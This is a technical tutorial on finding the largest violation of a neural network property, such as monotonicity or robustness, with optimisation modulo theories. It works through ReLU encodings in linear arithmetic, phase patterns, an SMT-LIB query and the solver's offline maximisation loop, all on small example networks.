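# Finding the worst-case violation of a neural network property with optimisation modulo theories

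## From whether a rule is broken to how badly

Neural network verification means proving or refuting a statement about every input a trained network could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A verifier returns either a proof that a rule holds or an input at which it fails. An optimisation modulo theories (OMT) solver also finds the largest amount by which the rule fails, and the input where this happens.

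### Networks, rules and counterexamples

A neural network is a function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron with a positive total is active and outputs the total unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant. The graph of the resulting function consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

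A toy lending model with three neurons is enough to show most of what matters. Its input is a salary s between 0 and 8, in tens of thousands of dollars, and its output is a loan in the same unit:

f(s) = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 4) + 2·ReLU(s − 6)

The loan equals the salary up to a salary of 4. Above 4, the second neuron becomes active and the loan falls, reaching 2 at a salary of 6. At that point the third neuron also becomes active, and the loan rises to 4 at the top of the range.

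A specification is a rule that the network must obey on a stated set of inputs. The lending model breaks a common one, monotonicity, which here means that a higher salary should never lower the approved loan. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) define monotonicity formally as f(x) ≤ f(x′) for any two inputs x and x′ that agree in every feature except the monotonic ones, where x′ is at least as large as x.

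The "all else equal" clause matters here. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) examine a shortcut that drops the clause. It draws random pairs of applicants and counts how often the one with the higher salary gets the lower output. They prove that a strictly monotonic function can fail this test on close to half of all pairs because another feature influences the output much more strongly.

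Robustness is the other common rule. It requires that every small change to a given input, up to a stated radius, leave the output nearly the same or, for a classifier, leave the predicted label unchanged.

A counterexample is an input, or for monotonicity a pair of inputs, that violates the specification. Its violation size measures how badly. For monotonicity, this is the drop f(x) − f(x′). For robustness, it is the distance the output has moved or, with a classifier, the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the largest value of this difference in scores within the allowed radius the "worst-case margin". If this margin is below zero for every wrong label, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

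### From satisfiability to optimisation

A solver takes such a question as a logical formula that encodes the network and the rule. In the oldest form of the task, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the solver decides whether some choice of truth values makes it true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) allows statements about numbers or other objects in place of the variables, and a background theory defines what those statements mean.

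For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic, which covers linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. It allows a multiplication only if at least one factor is a rational constant (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), so it includes 3x − 2y ≤ 7 but not xy ≤ 7.

Here is a formula of three lines, all of which must hold together:

```
x + y ≤ 10
x ≥ 6  or  y ≥ 8
if y ≥ 8, then x ≥ 3
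```

A SAT solver treats the four inequalities as labels and ignores their arithmetic meaning. It could therefore set y ≥ 8, x ≥ 3 and the first line all to true. Arithmetic rules this out, because x and y would then add up to at least 11. An SMT solver therefore pairs a SAT solver, which proposes a set of inequalities to make true, with an arithmetic solver, which checks whether any real numbers fit them all. Once that proposal is rejected, y must be below 8 and x at least 6. The numbers x = 6 and y = 0 fit, so they are satisfying values. If every proposal had failed, the formula would be unsatisfiable.

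In verification, the formula describes a counterexample, so any values that satisfy it give an input that breaks the rule. If no values satisfy it, that proves the rule holds. The if-then line was included because a ReLU neuron has the same form: if the total is positive, then the output equals the total.

OMT adds an objective to the formula, for instance "make y as large as possible". The values x = 6, y = 0 and x = 7, y = 1 still satisfy the three lines above, but only x = 6, y = 4 is optimal. Sebastiani and Tomasi (2014), in *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs*, define the problem as finding the satisfying values that minimise a chosen cost variable. By convention, the minimum is +∞ if the formula is unsatisfiable and −∞ if the cost has no minimum. Maximisation is defined symmetrically. One of their motivating examples is a railway crossing, where the engineer wants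 the shortest closing time that still preserves safety.

The idea does not depend on linear arithmetic. Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli (2024), in *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*, represent an OMT problem as a formula, a term to optimise and an ordering that determines which of the term's values are better. Their small examples include finding the largest integer whose square is below 20, which is 4, and problems about strings of letters. For a neural network, the formula describes the network and the conditions for a counterexample, and the term to maximise is the size of the violation.

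### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose the lender uses a verifier to check whether the loan ever falls as salary rises. The verifier could correctly return the salaries 4 and 4.0001, between which the loan drops by 0.0001, or one dollar. It could also return 4 and 6, between which the loan drops by 20,000 dollars, half of the model's output range. A satisfiability solver stops at the first satisfying values it finds, regardless of how large the drop is. A lender who received the one-dollar pair might reasonably attribute the drop to rounding and deploy the model.

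Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex has a first phase that finds a point meeting all the constraints, and usually a second that moves from there to the best such point. Reluplex leaves out the second phase, because answering a satisfiability question does not require finding the best point.

The largest possible drop in the loan is enough to determine which tolerances the network satisfies. If that drop is 2, the rule "the loan never falls by more than t" holds for every t of 2 or more and fails for every smaller t. Asking whether the loan ever falls by more than a fixed amount, such as 10,000 dollars, checks only one tolerance, which works if somebody knows the right one beforehand. The maximum is also a guarantee about applicants nobody tested, since no pair of applicants anywhere in the domain has a larger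 drop.

How often a rule fails is different from how badly it fails, and the two are easy to confuse. Alif and Afrin studied models that several data holders train jointly without pooling their data. Across six tasks, they found that models trained without any monotonicity constraint broke standard rules on 7% to 87% of the input domain. They also give a certificate that limits this share, based on checking the function's slope at 2,000 random inputs. If none of them breaks the rule, then with 95% confidence the rule fails on at most 0.15% of the domain. They state that this bound gives no information about the worst case.

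For example, suppose the lending model's fall of 20,000 dollars occurred entirely between salaries of 4 and 4.008, a thousandth of the range. The 2,000 random salaries would all fall outside that interval about one time in seven. The certificate would then be true, even though the loss of 20,000 dollars could still occur.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) train networks to replace a slow calculation that finds the cheapest safe operating point for a power grid. A bad prediction can push a voltage, a generator or a line past its limit. The violations were mostly minor on 5,000 test scenarios, but the verified bounds over the whole input domain were larger than any violation in the test set. The researchers treat those bounds as a safety ceiling for deployment.

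They then penalised worst-case violations during training. For the networks that predict generator settings, this cut the verified worst-case violation of generator power by at least 55%. A yes-or-no verdict cannot show a partial improvement like this, because it stays "violated" as long as any violation remains.

Repair also requires finding the maximum violation. Sivaraman and colleagues correct a non-monotonic network at prediction time by raising an output that is too low to the highest output at any smaller input. The lending model offers a loan of 3 at a salary of 5. A salary of 3.1 is a valid counterexample because someone earning 3.1 is offered 3.1, but raising the offer to 3.1 would still leave it below the loan of 4 offered at a salary of 4. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore use OMT instead of SMT when they need the counterexample that violates the rule most.

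### Found, bounded and exact

Reports of a "worst-case violation" can refer to quite different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Write M for the true maximum. Then

violation found by search ≤ M ≤ bound from a relaxation

Any counterexample gives a lower bound on M. Random testing produces such bounds, and so does gradient search, which starts from some input and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the violation fastest. Gradient search is quick and often good, but it can stall. Suppose it starts in the lending model with salaries of 7 and 7.5. The violation grows as the lower salary rises and the higher one falls, until the two meet at 7.25 with a violation of zero. No small step improves on that, so the search ends without a counterexample, even though there is a drop of 2 at slightly lower salaries. Restarting from other points helps, but it can't prove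 that no larger violation exists.

A relaxation instead bounds the worst violation from above. It replaces the exact network with a looser description that allows everything the network can do and more, chosen so that the maximum is easy to compute. A common choice lets each neuron output anything between max(0, z) and the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. For the lending model, this gives an upper bound of 6, while the true maximum is 2. The bound is sound but may still be useless. If the lender can tolerate a drop of 3, the model is acceptable, but a bound of 6 cannot confirm it.

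Research on robustness has studied the gap between the upper and lower bounds in its own right. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares relaxation bounds with the results of gradient attacks on image classifiers of three sizes. (It minimises the margin of the correct label, so the attack gives the upper bound rather than the lower one.) An established relaxation, α-CROWN, was extremely loose in almost all cases, especially on large networks. The new method narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it, and the paper argues that every convex relaxation must become loose once the permitted changes are large enough.

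Showing that M is the exact maximum requires an input that attains M and a proof that no input exceeds it. The proof can be the slower part. Sebastiani and Tomasi timed their solver on two sets of problems, neither of which contained neural networks. On packing and scheduling problems, the solver reached a first solution almost at once, but on average it spent more than half of the total time proving that nothing better than its best solution existed. On industrial formulas it spent hardly any time on the proof, so the proof time depends heavily on the problem.

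Some published figures are only upper bounds on the maximum violation. The verifier that Giraud and colleagues use decides only whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, so they call it repeatedly to narrow the interval that contains the maximum. When a call times out, they raise the lower end of the interval anyway, so the final figure is still a valid upper bound but may be well above the true maximum.

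### A short history

Optimisation entered SMT in 2006, when Robert Nieuwenhuis and Albert Oliveras introduced a framework for MaxSMT, in which a solver may give up some constraints but tries to lose as little as possible. In 2010, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues attached costs to true-or-false choices. Sebastiani and Tomasi introduced costs over real-valued quantities, which are needed to measure the size of a violation, in a 2012 conference paper that they expanded in 2014. They knew of no earlier SMT solver that could minimise such a cost. Meanwhile, dedicated neural network verifiers could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons before 2017, when Reluplex proved yes-or-no properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. In 2020, Sivaraman and colleagues combined the two lines of work by using OptiMathSAT, an OMT solver that grew out of Sebastiani and Tomasi's work,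 to find the largest monotonicity violations of ReLU networks. OMT has since spread well beyond linear arithmetic, and *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) lists procedures for nonlinear arithmetic and for the fixed-width binary numbers that computers use.

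## Writing the network and the rule as linear arithmetic

An OMT solver needs the network and the rule as linear equations and inequalities, connected by "and", "or" and "if", before it can search for the largest violation. For a ReLU network this translation is exact. For every input in the domain, the formula has a satisfying assignment, and any such assignment sets the output variable to the value the network computes in exact arithmetic.

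The lending model falls only once, so here is a slightly larger network whose output falls in two places. Its input x lies between 0 and 5:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 2) − 5·ReLU(x − 3) + 3·ReLU(x − 4)

The function f has outputs 0, 1, 0, 3, 1 and 2 at the inputs x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with straight lines in between. The rule is that f must never fall as x rises. f breaks this rule twice, falling by 1 between inputs 1 and 2 and by 2 between inputs 3 and 4.

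### One neuron at a time

Each neuron gets two variables, y for its total and z for its output. Katz and colleagues call them the backward-facing and forward-facing variables, because y connects the neuron to the layer before it and z to the layer after. Take a neuron with inputs p and q, weights 3 and −2, and bias 1. Its part of the formula has three lines:

```
y = 3p − 2q + 1
if y > 0, then z = y
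if y ≤ 0, then z = 0
```

Sivaraman and colleagues use these two implications. Exactly one of them applies for each value of y, so the values of p and q determine y and z. Neurons in the next layer use z as an input. An output neuron with no ReLU needs only the equation.

The equation is linear because the weights are constants. Computers store them as floating-point numbers, each of which is a fraction, so they go into the formula without rounding. If the weights are unknown, for example when someone wants to find weights that would repair the network, 3p becomes w·p, a product of two unknowns, and the formula is no longer linear. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) treats this as a basic distinction between questions about a network's inputs and questions about its parameters.

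Wurm also proves that the formula's size grows linearly with the network's. For example, the aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs need 600 implications. His proof covers any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, including step functions and the leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope for negative totals.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) write the neuron as two equivalences: z = y exactly when y > 0, and z = 0 exactly when y ≤ 0. As printed, the formula has no solution when the total y is exactly zero, because the first equivalence then requires z to differ from 0 while the second requires z to be 0. Losing isolated points seldom changes a yes-or-no answer, since a counterexample usually has others right beside it. It matters more for optimisation, because the worst violation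 tends to be on a crease, where some neuron's total is exactly zero. In the example, the worst violation occurs at inputs 3 and 4, and the equivalences would exclude both. The two implications keep these points because they allow z = 0 when y = 0.

### Phase patterns

A phase pattern is a choice of active or inactive for every ReLU neuron. Fixing the pattern removes the conditionals from the formula. An active neuron contributes y > 0 and z = y, while an inactive one contributes y ≤ 0 and z = 0. The remaining constraints are all linear equations and inequalities, so the network is linear on the inputs that fit the pattern, and finding the largest violation among those inputs is a linear program.

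The example network has five such pieces. Number its neurons from 1 to 5 in the order of the formula:

| Input x | Active neurons | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | x |
| above 1, up to 2 | 1, 2 | 2 − x |
| above 2, up to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3x − 6 |
| above 3, up to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 − 2x |
| above 4, up to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | x − 3 |

(At x = 0 the first neuron's total is zero and it counts as inactive, but z = y still holds there, so a separate row would add nothing.)

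Because the inequality y > 0 is strict, a pattern can exclude points on its own boundary. If both inputs of a pair lie in the fourth row, their drop can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it, because x = 3 belongs to the third row. The overall maximum is unaffected, since the neighbouring pattern contains x = 3. An encoder can avoid the gap by writing each neuron as "y ≥ 0 and z = y, or y ≤ 0 and z = 0". Both cases then include y = 0, where they both give z = 0, so every pattern includes its boundary.

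A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ phase patterns. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers given the plain encoding showed this exponential growth in practice, which limited the approach to very small networks, so they built ReLU into the solver as its own constraint. However, a solver does not have to choose all phases at once. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also defines partial patterns, in which some neurons are active, some inactive and the rest undetermined.

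If a neuron's total y is known to lie between l and u, these bounds can determine its phase before the search starts. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the neuron stably active if l is at least 0, stably inactive if u is at most 0, and unstable otherwise. A stable neuron can be encoded without implications, as z = y if it is active or z = 0 if it is inactive.

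In the example, the total of neuron 1 is x, which is never negative, so this neuron is stably active. The other four are unstable on the full domain. On the narrower range from 2.5 to 3.5, neurons 2 and 3 are always active and neuron 5 is always inactive. Only neuron 4 is still unstable, which leaves 2 patterns instead of 16.

Interval arithmetic gives such bounds with the least computation. For an upper bound on a total, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest value of its input and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds up the products and the bias. For a lower bound, it swaps the largest and smallest values. This is exact for the first layer as long as the input features vary independently, but in deeper layers it ignores that the neurons depend on the same inputs. For the output of the example network, it gives a range from −18 to 20, although the true range is 0 to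 3. If a second layer contained the neuron ReLU(f(x) + 1), that neuron would always be active, but interval arithmetic could not establish this.

Linear programs give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but take more computation. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. In their tests on a classifier of handwritten digits, weaker bounds slowed a mixed-integer solver. The average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when they computed bounds over all valid images instead of only the small permitted changes to one image. A search for the largest violation anywhere in the domain cannot restrict the inputs in this way, so it starts from weaker bounds.

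Bounds keep tightening during the search because each phase the solver fixes narrows the range of other neurons' totals. In experiments on the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that choosing phases for about 10% of the neurons determined all the others.

### Two copies for monotonicity

Monotonicity compares the outputs at two inputs, so the formula has to contain the network twice. Both copies have the same weights, but each has its own variables. The pair query for feature i is then:

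```
the first copy computes f(x) from x
the second copy computes f(x′) from x′
x[i] ≤ x′[i]
x[k] = x′[k]  for every other feature k
v = f(x) − f(x′)
maximise v
```

The query does not need the constraint v > 0, even though a counterexample must satisfy f(x) > f(x′). A pair with x = x′ meets all the other conditions and gives v = 0, so the maximum is never negative. If the maximum is positive, the pair that attains it is a worst-case counterexample. If the maximum is 0, no pair has a positive v, so the rule holds.

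The maximum also has to exist. A ReLU network is continuous, so the maximum exists whenever every feature has a lower and an upper limit and the domain includes those limits. Adding the constraint v > 0 would make the formula unsatisfiable for a monotonic network, and the user would have to read "no values" as "no violation". Without that constraint, the solver returns a number whether or not the network is monotonic.

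Other rules can be written by changing only the link between the two inputs, which can be any set of linear constraints. Wurm uses two copies of the network to state that an output must not depend on secret features (the inputs agree on the public ones), and that a classification must stay the same when a protected attribute changes.

Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a function is monotonic in a set of features exactly when it is monotonic in each of them separately, so a verifier can check for violations one feature at a time. To find the largest violation, however, the query must let all the monotonic features rise together, because raising several at once can lower the output more than raising any one alone. For example, if a and b both range from 0 to 1, raising either one alone lowers the function 2 − a − b by at most 1, but raising both can lower it by 2.

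The second copy makes the problem harder to solve because it doubles the number of neurons, which raises the number of patterns from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. Katz and colleagues used the same construction for robustness over the whole domain, but could prove it only for small networks. A fixed-input query needs only one copy of the network, for the other input, because the output at the given input is a known number.

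A solver can avoid some of the extra computation if the query states that both copies are the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the query language that dedicated network verifiers share. Its `equal-to` declaration identifies a second copy of a network, and the paper names monotonicity as one of its uses. A verifier can then transfer the bounds it derives for one copy to the other. Version 1.0 prevented this because users had to merge the two copies into a single larger network.

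### What the objective may be

Sebastiani and Tomasi's definition has a single cost variable, but an equation such as v = f(x) − f(x′) can set it equal to any linear combination of inputs and outputs. The cost variable can also represent the output of a hidden neuron, which Strong and colleagues suggest maximising to learn which inputs the neuron responds to.

Many rules are already linear. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) considers a rule with a single inequality, c·y + b ≤ 0, where y is now the vector of the network's outputs. The network breaks the rule exactly when the maximum of the left-hand side is above 0. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) likewise defines the maximum violation of a linear inequality, and treats each inequality in a longer rule independently.

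Some quantities that do not look linear become so with an extra variable and a case distinction. For the absolute value t of a quantity a, and the maximum m of three outputs, the lines are:

```
if a ≥ 0, then t = a
if a < 0, then t = −a

m ≥ y1  and  m ≥ y2  and  m ≥ y3
m = y1  or   m = y2  or   m = y3
```

How much of this the formula needs depends on the direction of the optimisation. To minimise an absolute value, the two inequalities t ≥ a and t ≥ −a are enough, because the smallest t that satisfies both is the larger of a and −a. Maximising t needs the cases, because the inequalities alone give t no upper limit. Similarly, the line with "≥" is enough when minimising m, and the line with "or" is enough when maximising it. Bounds can also shorten the list, since, as Tjeng and colleagues note, an output can be dropped from the maximum if its upper bound is no higher than another output's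 lower bound.

The largest-coordinate distance between two inputs, which is the maximum of |x[j] − x′[j]| over all features j, combines both constructions. Minimising this distance d requires the constraints d ≥ x[j] − x′[j] and d ≥ x′[j] − x[j] for every feature. If the distance must instead stay within a fixed radius, the radius replaces d and no case distinction arises. The sum of the absolute differences can also be expressed, with one extra variable per feature.

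Euclidean distance is not linear, because it squares the differences. Minimising it turns the mixed-integer programs of Tjeng and colleagues into quadratic ones, which need a different kind of solver. Strong and colleagues mention that nonlinear objectives such as y² can be handled by adding layers to the network that approximate them. If ten straight pieces of equal width approximate y² between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.0025. The solver's answer is exact for the approximation, so the user has to allow for that error when drawing conclusions about y².

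Ratios cause a similar difficulty. A lender might care about the steepest fall, meaning the largest ratio of the drop in the loan to the rise in salary, but dividing one variable by another is not linear. Checking whether the drop ever exceeds c times the rise is linear if c is a constant, so repeating the check with different values of c narrows down the steepest fall.

### The example as a solver's input

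SMT-LIB is the standard input language of SMT solvers. It writes operators before their arguments, so x − 1 becomes `(- x 1.0)`. The standard itself has no command for optimisation, but OMT solvers such as OptiMathSAT and Z3 add `maximize`. Here is the pair query for the example network, with `xp` standing for x′:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)

(define-fun relu ((y Real) (z Real)) Bool
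  (and (=> (> y 0.0) (= z y))
       (=> (<= y 0.0) (= z 0.0))))

; first copy: input x, output f
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const f Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const z3 Real)
(declare-const z4 Real)
(declare-const z5 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 5.0)))
(assert (relu x z1))
(assert (relu (- x 1.0) z2))
(assert (relu (- x 2.0) z3))
(assert (relu (- x 3.0) z4))
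(assert (relu (- x 4.0) z5))
(assert (= f (+ z1 (* (- 2.0) z2) (* 4.0 z3)
                (* (- 5.0) z4) (* 3.0 z5))))

; second copy: input xp, output fp
(declare-const xp Real)
(declare-const fp Real)
(declare-const w1 Real)
(declare-const w2 Real)
(declare-const w3 Real)
(declare-const w4 Real)
(declare-const w5 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 xp) (<= xp 5.0)))
(assert (relu xp w1))
(assert (relu (- xp 1.0) w2))
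(assert (relu (- xp 2.0) w3))
(assert (relu (- xp 3.0) w4))
(assert (relu (- xp 4.0) w5))
(assert (= fp (+ w1 (* (- 2.0) w2) (* 4.0 w3)
                 (* (- 5.0) w4) (* 3.0 w5))))

; the rule and the violation size
(declare-const v Real)
(assert (<= x xp))
(assert (= v (- f fp)))

(maximize v)
(check-sat)
(get-objectives)
(get-value (x xp v))
```

`QF_LRA` means linear real arithmetic without quantifiers such as "for all". The definition of `relu` contains the two implications, and each use of it inserts the neuron's total directly, which saves a variable. With only one feature, there are no others to set equal.

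The correct answer is v = 2, at x = 3 and x′ = 4. Computing the neurons' outputs confirms that this pair is a counterexample. At input 3 the outputs are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so f = 3 − 4 + 4 = 3. At input 4 they are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so f = 4 − 6 + 8 − 5 = 1.

The table of pieces shows that no pair has a larger violation. Above an input of 2, the output peaks at 3 and then falls no lower than 1, so it drops by at most 2. For a pair that starts at an input of 2 or less, the output can drop by at most 1. The pair (1, 2), with a violation of 1, is still a local worst case because any small shift of either input makes the drop smaller, so gradient search could end there.

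Four neurons per copy are undetermined, so each copy has 16 patterns and the two copies together have 256 combinations. Most of these are impossible. If x − 4 is positive, then x − 3, x − 2 and x − 1 are too, so neuron 5 cannot be active while neuron 4 is inactive. Only the five patterns in the table remain for each copy, which gives 25 combinations. The condition x ≤ x′ removes those in which x lies on a later piece than x′, leaving 15. The formula doesn't state these restrictions, so the solver has to derive them from the inequalities, and how early it does so largely determines how long the search takes.

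The SMT-LIB file contains the network, neuron by neuron. A VNN-LIB query instead refers to the network in a separate file, which can be the file the developer deploys. Roy and colleagues say they designed it this way to avoid verifying a re-encoded copy that nobody runs. VNN-LIB allows declarations and assertions but has no command to maximise, so a user can ask whether the example network ever falls by more than 1.5, but has to repeat the query with other thresholds to find that the largest fall is 2.

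## How the solver reaches the maximum

Only 15 of the 256 combinations of phases in the example network's formula are possible. An OMT solver finds the largest violation by repeatedly searching for a combination that fits all the constraints, then using linear programming to maximise the violation within that combination.

### Searching the phases

An atom is a single statement that can be true or false, such as x − 3 > 0. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". The solver first rewrites the formula as clauses that must all hold. For a neuron with total y and output z, the two implications become:

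```
not (y > 0)  or  z = y
y > 0        or  z = 0
```

The condition y ≤ 0 is the negation of y > 0, so it needs no separate atom. A truth assignment that marks y > 0 as true or false at every neuron determines a phase pattern.

Most SMT solvers build the assignment by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The SAT solver guesses the value of one atom, then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, because the remaining literal must be true. For example, if it guesses that y > 0 is true, the first clause above forces z = y. When all the literals of some clause are false, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and returns to an earlier guess. It can jump back over many guesses at once if they did not contribute to the conflict.

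The arithmetic solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy the chosen equations and inequalities. Most SMT solvers do this with a version of the simplex method that Dutertre and de Moura designed for the purpose in 2006. It can add and withdraw constraints without starting again. If no numbers fit, the arithmetic solver returns a conflict set, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be true together. The SMT solver then adds the negation of this set as a new clause.

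Suppose the SAT solver marks x − 4 > 0 as true and x − 3 > 0 as false, so that neuron 5 is active and neuron 4 is inactive. No number x satisfies both, and the solver learns:

```
not (x − 4 > 0)  or  x − 3 > 0
```

This clause removes 64 of the 256 combinations, whatever the phases of the other neurons. Three such clauses for each copy of the network leave it with five patterns, so 25 combinations remain. Four more clauses, each linking the same neuron in the two copies through x ≤ x′, reduce these to the 15 possible ones.

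This division of labour is called lazy SMT. In practice, the arithmetic solver also checks partial assignments, a technique that Sebastiani and Tomasi describe as early pruning. One contradiction can then eliminate all the ways of completing a partial assignment. The arithmetic solver may also deduce the value of an atom that the SAT solver has not yet assigned. For example, it can deduce x − 3 > 0 from x − 4 > 0, which stops the SAT solver from wrongly guessing that x − 3 > 0 is false.

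Early pruning is weak on the plain encoding of a network. Until the search fixes a neuron's phase, neither z = y nor z = 0 has to hold, so z can be any number and the violation v can be arbitrarily large. A constraint such as v > 2 then rules out nothing. Adding the range of each output to the formula helps, for instance 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 for neuron 4, even though the other constraints already imply it. Sebastiani and Tomasi add redundant ranges for the same reason when they translate other optimisation problems into OMT.

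Another refinement, pure-literal filtering, can affect whether the solver reaches a maximum. For an inactive neuron, the SAT solver may mark z = y as false. This assignment is unnecessary because z = 0 already satisfies the second clause. But if the arithmetic solver receives z ≠ y as a constraint, it has to exclude the point where y and z are both zero, and the worst violation is often at such a point. The filter discards z ≠ y because it never appears in the original clauses.

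### Why the search cannot miss the maximum

Sebastiani and Tomasi state their results for minimising a cost, and setting the cost to −v makes them apply to maximising the violation v. Their Theorem 3.6 then implies that the maximum of v for the whole formula is the largest of its maxima over the separate truth assignments, if the collection of assignments is complete. A collection is complete if every full assignment that makes all the clauses true contains at least one member of the collection.

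The largest maximum across the members of the collection is the network's worst-case violation. Any values that satisfy the formula make each atom either true or false, so they fit some full assignment and therefore some member of the collection. That member's maximum is at least as large as the violation at those values. Conversely, any values that fit a member also satisfy the formula, so no member can contribute a violation that the network does not have.

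For the example network, the 15 possible combinations of phases form a complete collection, if neuron 1 counts as always active. Their maxima are:

| x lies in | x′ in 0 to 1 | x′ in 1 to 2 | x′ in 2 to 3 | x′ in 3 to 4 | x′ in 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | below 1 | 0 | below 0 |
| 1 to 2 | – | below 1 | below 1 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 2 to 3 | – | – | 0 | 2 | below 2 |
| 3 to 4 | – | – | – | below 2 | below 2 |
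| 4 to 5 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

An entry such as "below 2" means the violation gets arbitrarily close to 2 without reaching it, because a strict inequality excludes the endpoint. The largest entry, 2, is the maximum violation.

To find the maximum within a truth assignment, the solver has to solve a linear program over the numeric variables. By contrast, in MaxSMT, the older problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, the assignment alone determines how many are satisfied, so the solver only has to compare assignments.

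Computing the whole table would give the right answer, but the table could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries for a pair query on a network with 50 undetermined neurons. An OMT solver avoids computing most of them by using each maximum it finds to exclude every assignment that cannot exceed it.

### The offline procedure

The simpler of Sebastiani and Tomasi's two procedures, called offline, uses an existing SMT solver as a black box. Bjørner and Phan, in *νZ*, give a very similar loop for the optimiser in Microsoft's SMT solver Z3, already written for maximisation. With u as the largest violation found so far, the loop is:

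```
1  set u to −∞
2  ask the SMT solver for a truth assignment that fits the formula
3  if there is none, stop and return u and the stored pair
4  maximise v over that assignment by linear programming
5  set u to this maximum and store the pair that attains it
6  add the constraint v > u to the formula
7  go back to line 2
```

Line 2 is an ordinary satisfiability problem. On the first pass it puts no requirement on v, so the solver may return a pair with no violation. Line 4 keeps the phases the solver has chosen and moves the inputs to where v is largest under those phases. Because the SMT solver has already found a point that meets all the constraints, simplex needs only its second phase, which Reluplex leaves out. Line 6 excludes every pair that is no better than the stored one. The loop ends at line 3 when the solver finds no remaining pair, which proves that no pair has a violation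 above u.

Without the linear program in line 4, the loop can run forever. In the combination with x in 0 to 1 and x′ in 1 to 2, the SMT solver might return violations of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, all valid improvements from the same truth assignment, without ever reaching 1. With line 4, the first visit to this combination gives 1.

The search terminates because the formula has finitely many atoms and therefore finitely many truth assignments. Once the solver has maximised v over one assignment, the constraint v > u excludes that assignment from the rest of the search. The number of assignments can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but Sebastiani and Tomasi show that polynomial space is enough if the SAT solver regularly deletes learned clauses it no longer needs, as most SAT solvers do.

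Bjørner and Phan's loop can force progress by adding a clause that forbids the current assignment, instead of v > u or in addition to it. They use this for difference logic, a restricted form of arithmetic that may be unable to express v > u.

### Three calls on the example network

Suppose the first call returns the combination with x in 0 to 1 and x′ in 1 to 2. The SMT solver might have found the pair (0.5, 1.5), where both outputs are 0.5 and the violation is 0. On these pieces f(x) = x and f(x′) = 2 − x′, so the linear program maximises

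v = x − (2 − x′) = x + x′ − 2

and finds v = 1 at the pair (1, 2). The solver adds v > 1 to the formula.

Gradient search could end at this pair, but the constraint v > 1 sends the SMT solver to a different combination, however far away it is. Say the second call returns the one with x in 2 to 3 and x′ in 3 to 4. Now the linear program maximises

v = (3x − 6) − (9 − 2x′) = 3x + 2x′ − 15

and finds v = 2 at the pair (3, 4). The solver adds v > 2.

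The third call finds no assignment, so the maximum is 2. This call requires the most computation because it has to rule out all 15 possible combinations, along with any impossible ones that learned clauses have not yet removed, while the first two calls each needed to find only one suitable combination.

The number of calls depends on the order in which the SAT solver proposes combinations. If it had started with the best one, two calls would have been enough. In the worst case, it would go through every distinct value in the table, from "below 0" up to 2, and need seven calls.

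### Maxima that are approached, infinite or unfinished

Strict inequalities complicate line 6. Suppose the solver starts with both x and x′ in the piece from 3 to 4, where the violation approaches 2 without reaching it. If the solver then added v > 2, it would exclude the pair (3, 4) from the neighbouring combination, which is the true worst case.

Sebastiani and Tomasi handle this in two steps. The linear program first treats every strict inequality as if it allowed equality, which gives v = 2 at x = 3 and x′ = 4. This point violates x > 3, so the solver restores the strict inequalities and checks whether any other point in the combination has v ≥ 2. If one does, the combination reaches the maximum. Here none does, so the solver adds v ≥ 2 instead of v > 2. This constraint excludes the current combination but keeps the pair (3, 4), which the next call finds.

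The second check is necessary because the linear program may return a point on the boundary of a strict inequality even though an equally good point exists elsewhere. In this check, the arithmetic solver replaces a strict inequality such as x > 3 with x ≥ 3 + ε, where ε is a positive number too small to affect any other comparison. The solver treats ε as a symbol throughout the calculation, so it never has to choose a value for it.

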